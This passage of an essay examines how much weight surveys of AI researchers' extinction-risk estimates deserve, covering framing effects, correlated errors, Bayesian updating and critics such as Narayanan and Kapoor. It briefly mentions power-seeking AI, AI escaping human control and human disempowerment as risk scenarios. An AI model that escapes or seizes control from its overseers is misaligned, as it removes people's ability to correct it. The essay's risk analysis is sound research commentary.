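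The Institute also tested whether participants who made more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI as well as for the other threats. This is a weak test, because luck has a large effect on a score based on 38 questions, and that pushes any correlation toward zero. Still, neither side can use these results to claim that it has the better forecasters.

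### Does being wrong about speed matter for extinction?

Predictions about milestones show how well researchers judge the pace of AI progress, while the extinction questions are mostly about how dangerous the resulting AI would be. So a researcher can be badly wrong about when a machine will prove a theorem and still be right about whether people could control it.

Correcting the predicted pace of AI progress would also change the extinction answers only modestly. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that HLMI would cause extinction. If they go from 80% sure to certain that HLMI will arrive this century, their answer to the hundred-year question rises from 8% to 10%, and their answer to the broad outcome question doesn't change.

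The respondents' answers to the general extinction question barely changed while their HLMI date came forward by 13 years. Faster progress could also make AI more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research, but the respondents don't seem to have reasoned that way. Perhaps they thought speed had little to do with the danger, or gave a familiar-sounding percentage without connecting it to their timelines.

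Some researchers may have put the general extinction risk near zero because they thought very capable AI was centuries away or impossible. The record counts most against their answers, and people with that view now have good reason to reconsider. Nobody knows how many researchers answered low for this reason, since the survey had no question about the reasons for their percentages. Researchers who expected highly capable systems but thought they would be easy to control have learned much less from the Navier–Stokes proof, because it shows what such a system can do when people give it a problem, not what it would do if they lost control of it.

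## Are the medians evidence about the risk itself?

People cite the ESPAI medians to argue that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, that the risk deserves study, and that it is roughly 5%. The surveys could measure researchers' opinions accurately and still provide very little evidence about the risk itself.

The claim about opinions is fairly safe. In 2023, about 1,560 researchers gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and that is true regardless of what nonrespondents think.

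Readers can easily take the medians as evidence about the size of the risk. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most of the probabilities people hear from experts, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established method. When an AI researcher says 20%, listeners assume that number does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who gives your portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. You would feel misled, even though the adviser may have honestly reported an opinion.

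### Past cases, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect and aggregate researchers' numbers. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a number must be able to explain where the number came from. A forecaster could justify the number with past cases, a theory or a personal track record, but they think all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability.

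Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. For example, Greece leaving the eurozone would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could still compare it with other failed negotiations or forced currency changes. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

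A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, using physical equations that relate an asteroid's energy to how often such impacts occur and how much damage they do. Researchers estimating the risk from AI have no comparable equations.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project that is a little like the asteroid method. In the project, called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. One advantage is that the forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked within a few years. But an AI system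 that helps a fraudster may have little in common with one that escapes human control, whereas small and large asteroids obey the same physics.

That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who forecast many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million disaster gets 1%. It is surprisingly hard to tell from their scores which forecaster is better. If the floor is ε, the average gap between their logarithmic scores is on the order of ε², because few events fall below the floor and the floor worsens the score only slightly on each. Random variation in the scores stays about the same, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that is around a hundred million. With the Brier score, another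 common measure, it is around a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". I think that goes too far. Overall scores can't detect it, but checking how often the rare events happen could. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred unlikely events would be enough to identify most people who habitually say 1% when they should say one in a million. The ESPAI respondents have never taken such a test, though, and passing it wouldn't prove that their skill carries over to AI.

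### How careful were the respondents?

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He would rather see funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. He is surely right about the effort involved, since half of the respondents finished the survey in 16 minutes or less. AI Impacts says a random subset of respondents get extra open-ended questions, but most people just type a number.

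Dietterich also objects that respondents must assume for some questions that HLMI will exist, and that almost any answer could then sound alarming. This objection applies only to the broad outcome question. The direct questions didn't include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

A more careful analysis would still depend on judgment. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke down the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

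0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The product happens to match the 5% that the typical ESPAI respondent gives. It would fall to 1.6% if every step were 10 percentage points less likely, and rise to almost 13% if every step were 10 points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Breaking the risk into steps helps people see where they disagree, which a single percentage can't do, but each of the six inputs is still a guess.

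Even a correct 5% might not be the number a government needs. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what people who give these probabilities assume about efforts to prevent the disaster. For an asteroid, the useful figure is the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The ESPAI questions don't mention precautions. Someone who sees a 20% risk without strict regulation and a 2% risk with it, and thinks regulation very likely, might answer 5%. A minister who took that answer as a reason not to regulate would be making a serious mistake, because the same respondent puts the risk without strict regulation at 20%.

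Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully predicted how much computing power the world would want but gave little thought to what form it would take. They could have predicted the amount exactly and still not have foreseen laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a 5% chance of extinction includes no information about what would cause it.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls an estimated probability of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining experts' answers turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Her chart shows answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, not the ESPAI, but her objection applies equally to both. She also quotes Grace and colleagues' warning that their respondents do not seem to be accurate forecasters in general.

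### Why ask for guesses at all?

Grace agrees with much of this. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says the best response is often to analyze the problem urgently and in more depth, not to act on the exact numbers. She still thinks there are two good reasons to ask.

People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. The survey shows that it is false, whether or not the respondents are good forecasters. The public therefore loses that reason for reassurance, even if researchers can't put a reliable number on the risk.

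Grace's other reason is that policy already depends on guesses. Governments guess at the size of a technology's benefits and harms whether they rush it or regulate it. She would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but without one she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof, because they are asking the state to limit what others may do. The disagreement is partly political. Grace is asking whose estimate is likely to be most accurate, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking which estimates a government may use to justify coercion, so someone could accept both positions.

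But Grace's argument shows only that decision-makers need some estimate, not that they should get it from machine learning researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to trust anyone's numbers, they would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%.

Outside AI Impacts, few people defend the medians themselves, but some defend the idea that experts' worry is evidence. Chappell (2026), a philosopher, argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. In the discussion below the essay, Chappell adds that superintelligence is more likely to arrive during a decade in which progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts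 think it could come soon. Another participant, David Mathers, argues more generally that because anyone can misjudge an argument, it makes sense to move some way toward informed people who disagree with you, even if you find their arguments unconvincing.

Others in the same discussion reject this. One replies that people should evaluate arguments, not who makes them. Another, Yarrow Bouchard, says that climate scientists deserve deference because of how their field produces knowledge. Bouchard argues that many clever people sharing an opinion is not a reason to defer to them, since plenty of clever people believe in alien visitors.

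AI researchers know far more than the public about how AI systems work and what might soon be possible, which is relevant to the risk. But their field has no tested method for turning that knowledge into a probability of extinction, and Field found that many experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. It therefore seems reasonable to move one's own estimate of the risk some way toward theirs, though much less than one would toward climate scientists' estimates of warming.

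### How big must a risk be to deserve study?

A risk can deserve study even if its probability is far below 5%, and the case for studying it may not require an estimate at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be, not because he was convinced of the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

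By the same arithmetic, the case for research holds even if the survey's figure is much too high, though not if the error is enormous. If the ESPAI's 5% were ten times too high, the real figure would be 0.5%, which with about 8.2 billion people alive still means an expected 41 million deaths. If it were 600,000 times too high, the factor by which the public's answers fell in the odds experiment, the expected number would be about 700, fewer than many ordinary hazards kill every day.

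That changes if future generations count too, because the loss is then so large that almost any probability of it would justify almost any effort to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists is enough reason to believe, since the reward is infinite. They have a point, but if a tiny chance is enough, the argument doesn't depend on the survey, and the survey's defects don't weaken it.

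### How much does averaging help?

In 1906, people at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, guessed how much the meat of an ox would weigh. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198. Some guesses were far too high and others far too low, but the errors mostly canceled out. Defenders of surveys hope that errors will cancel out in the same way when thousands of researchers give rough answers about AI.

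A simple identity supports them up to a point. For any set of answers,

(mean − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − variance of the answers.

The variance is never negative, so by this measure the mean can't be further from the truth than a typical respondent's answer. This supports Grace's suggestion that the average is more accurate than the typical individual, but the average can still be badly wrong. Suppose someone with perfect judgment would put the chance of extinction at 1%. The mean answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 16.2%, so it would be off by 15.2 points. The typical error of one randomly chosen respondent would be √(15.2² + 23²), or about 28 points.

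It is wrong to the extent that people make the same mistake. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much this matters in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose that J people give estimates, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J. For n people with completely independent errors, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the whole group is worth:

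n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.1 between respondents, the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey give about as much information as 10 independent respondents (2,778/278.7). The table compares the 2023 group with the 149 people who answered the general extinction question in 2022.

| Correlation between errors | What 149 answers are worth | What 2,778 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,778 |
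| 0.01 | 60 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective sample size, n, can't rise above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between respondents, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.1, increasing the sample from 149 to 2,778 adds the equivalent of about half an independent respondent.

Nobody knows the real correlation between researchers' extinction estimates. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) lists correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In a study at *Time* magazine, where 13 managers and salespeople forecast annual advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Experts tend to have similar training, see the same data and read each other's opinions. These figures don't carry over directly to AI, because experts also agree when they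 are all correct.

The spread of answers to a single question can't reveal a shared error, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction. AI researchers' wide disagreement about extinction therefore doesn't show that their errors are mostly independent. Suppose that the standard deviation of 23 points comes only from individual errors, and that these make up 90% of the total variance. The shared error would then have a standard deviation of 23 × √(0.1/0.9), or about 7.7 points. The mean would typically be off by about that much, although its standard error is only 0.6 points.

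AI researchers could plausibly share some sources of error. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who believe this will easily accept that AI could change it for the worse. Researchers might also share a tendency to underestimate the risk, since few people like to think that their work endangers everyone.

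The framing effects are more direct evidence of shared error, because they show that wording can shift a whole group's answers together. Part of the gap between the four extinction questions, though, comes from differences in what they cover. Asking the question in several ways helps address shared error and adding respondents does not, so AI Impacts probably gained more from its four wordings than from its thousands of extra participants. But all four ask for percentages, so any error caused by that format affects them all.

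Shendruk's phrase "baseless number" is accurate only if each answer contains no information. The formula estimates how many independent answers a sample is worth, not how good those answers are. Ten independent guesses are modestly useful if the people making them know a little about the subject. On a question that nobody can check, ten such guesses may be about the best anyone can get, but they justify less confidence than a sample of 2,778 suggests.

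### How far should a 5% median change your mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds. The odds that the risk is serious, after seeing the survey, are

prior odds × P(median of 5% if the risk is serious) / P(median of 5% if it is negligible).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the result fits one hypothesis than the other. "Serious" could mean that someone with perfect judgment would put the chance of extinction at several percent or more, and "negligible" that they would put it below one in a thousand. For simplicity, these definitions leave out the probabilities in between.

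Suppose, for illustration, that a survey has a 60% chance of producing a median of about 5% if the risk is serious and a 40% chance if it is negligible. That median is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is serious. For someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the risk is serious, seeing that result would raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 1.5 to 99, or a probability of about 1.5%. The table shows the results for other illustrative inputs.

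| Chance that the risk is serious, before the survey | After, ratio 1 | After, ratio 1.5 | After, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |

At a ratio of 1.5, two people who disagreed strongly before the survey will still disagree strongly after it. Only a ratio of 5 or more makes much difference, and even that barely moves someone who starts at 0.01%.

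Narayanan and Kapoor, Dietterich and Shendruk mainly dispute the ratio. If researchers have no special knowledge of the subject, they would give much the same answers whether AI is harmless or deadly, so the ratio would be close to 1. The doubts about who replied and the researchers' uneven record on milestones are also reasons to put it closer to 1. Grace and Mathers would put it higher, because people who build AI should be at least somewhat more worried if it is dangerous.

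Framing effects also lower the ratio. Imagine a survey that is quite informative, with a 90% chance of giving a 5% median if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it is negligible. The ratio is 9. Now suppose there is also a probability f that the wording and the percentage box would have produced 5% regardless of what researchers believed. The ratio becomes

[f + 0.9(1 − f)] / [f + 0.1(1 − f)].

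The ratio falls to 3.3 if f is 20%, and to 1.5 if f is 60%. The ESPAI's own wordings change the answers by only about a factor of two, which is too little to suggest a high f. The odds experiment is a better reason to think f could be large, because it raises the possibility that people type 5% when they simply mean "unlikely". Repeating that experiment with AI researchers would therefore help a lot to narrow down the ratio.

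With a sample this large, treating the answers as independent can also greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose each of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question favors "serious" by a ratio of just 1.01. If the answers were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.01^1321, or about 500,000, which would convince nearly anyone. If shared errors make them worth only ten independent answers, the ratio is about 1.1.

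Bayes' rule also implies that anyone who would have found a median below about 5% reassuring has to accept that the actual result is at least a little worrying. With the illustrative numbers, a median below that level would have had a probability of 40% if the risk is serious and 60% if it is negligible, so it would have lowered a 1% belief that the risk is serious to about 0.7%. Skeptics can consistently call the survey completely uninformative only if they would have disregarded any result.

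### Does the same argument rule out confident low estimates?

According to Harford, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. If he is right, the same problem applies to an estimate of 0.01%, because every estimate lacks a reference class, a theory and a testable track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but that nobody can know for sure. Yet they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader's comment on the essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They address this kind of objection in a footnote, where they set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They say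 high estimates are the ones that need scrutiny because people use them to justify restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must make their case to the public, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

In the table above, an uninformative survey has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change anyone's estimate, whether they started at 1% or 50%. Showing that the ESPAI is uninformative therefore removes one argument for a high estimate without providing one for a low estimate.

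In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that society should press ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects. Alexander calls this kind of reasoning the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he writes, nobody could say what would happen, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

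He also shows that the estimate depends on the reference class. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, more intelligent successors have replaced earlier human species about a dozen times, which would put the risk near 100%, and neither comparison is obviously the right one.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. As with the ESPAI's five boxes, an even split depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular estimate, high or low. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot.

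The philosopher David Thorstad offers a better defense of low estimates in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He argues that strong claims about the future should start with very low probabilities, and that raising those probabilities requires good evidence. People can invent endless strong claims, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must be very improbable because they can't all be true. He thinks the claim that AI poses a large near-term risk is one of these strong claims, and that nobody has provided enough evidence for it.

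Chappell replies to Thorstad that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. That seems right to me, and the starting probability should also depend on how specific the claim is. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone should start very low. The general extinction question covers every possible route, including permanent disempowerment without any deaths, so it should start higher than any single story, though nobody has shown how much higher.

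A confident low estimate could still be justified, but only by evidence about AI and institutions, because a flawed survey of researchers can't support one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their later essay on AI as normal technology that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can keep control of it with fairly ordinary methods. If they are right, the risk may well be far below 5%.
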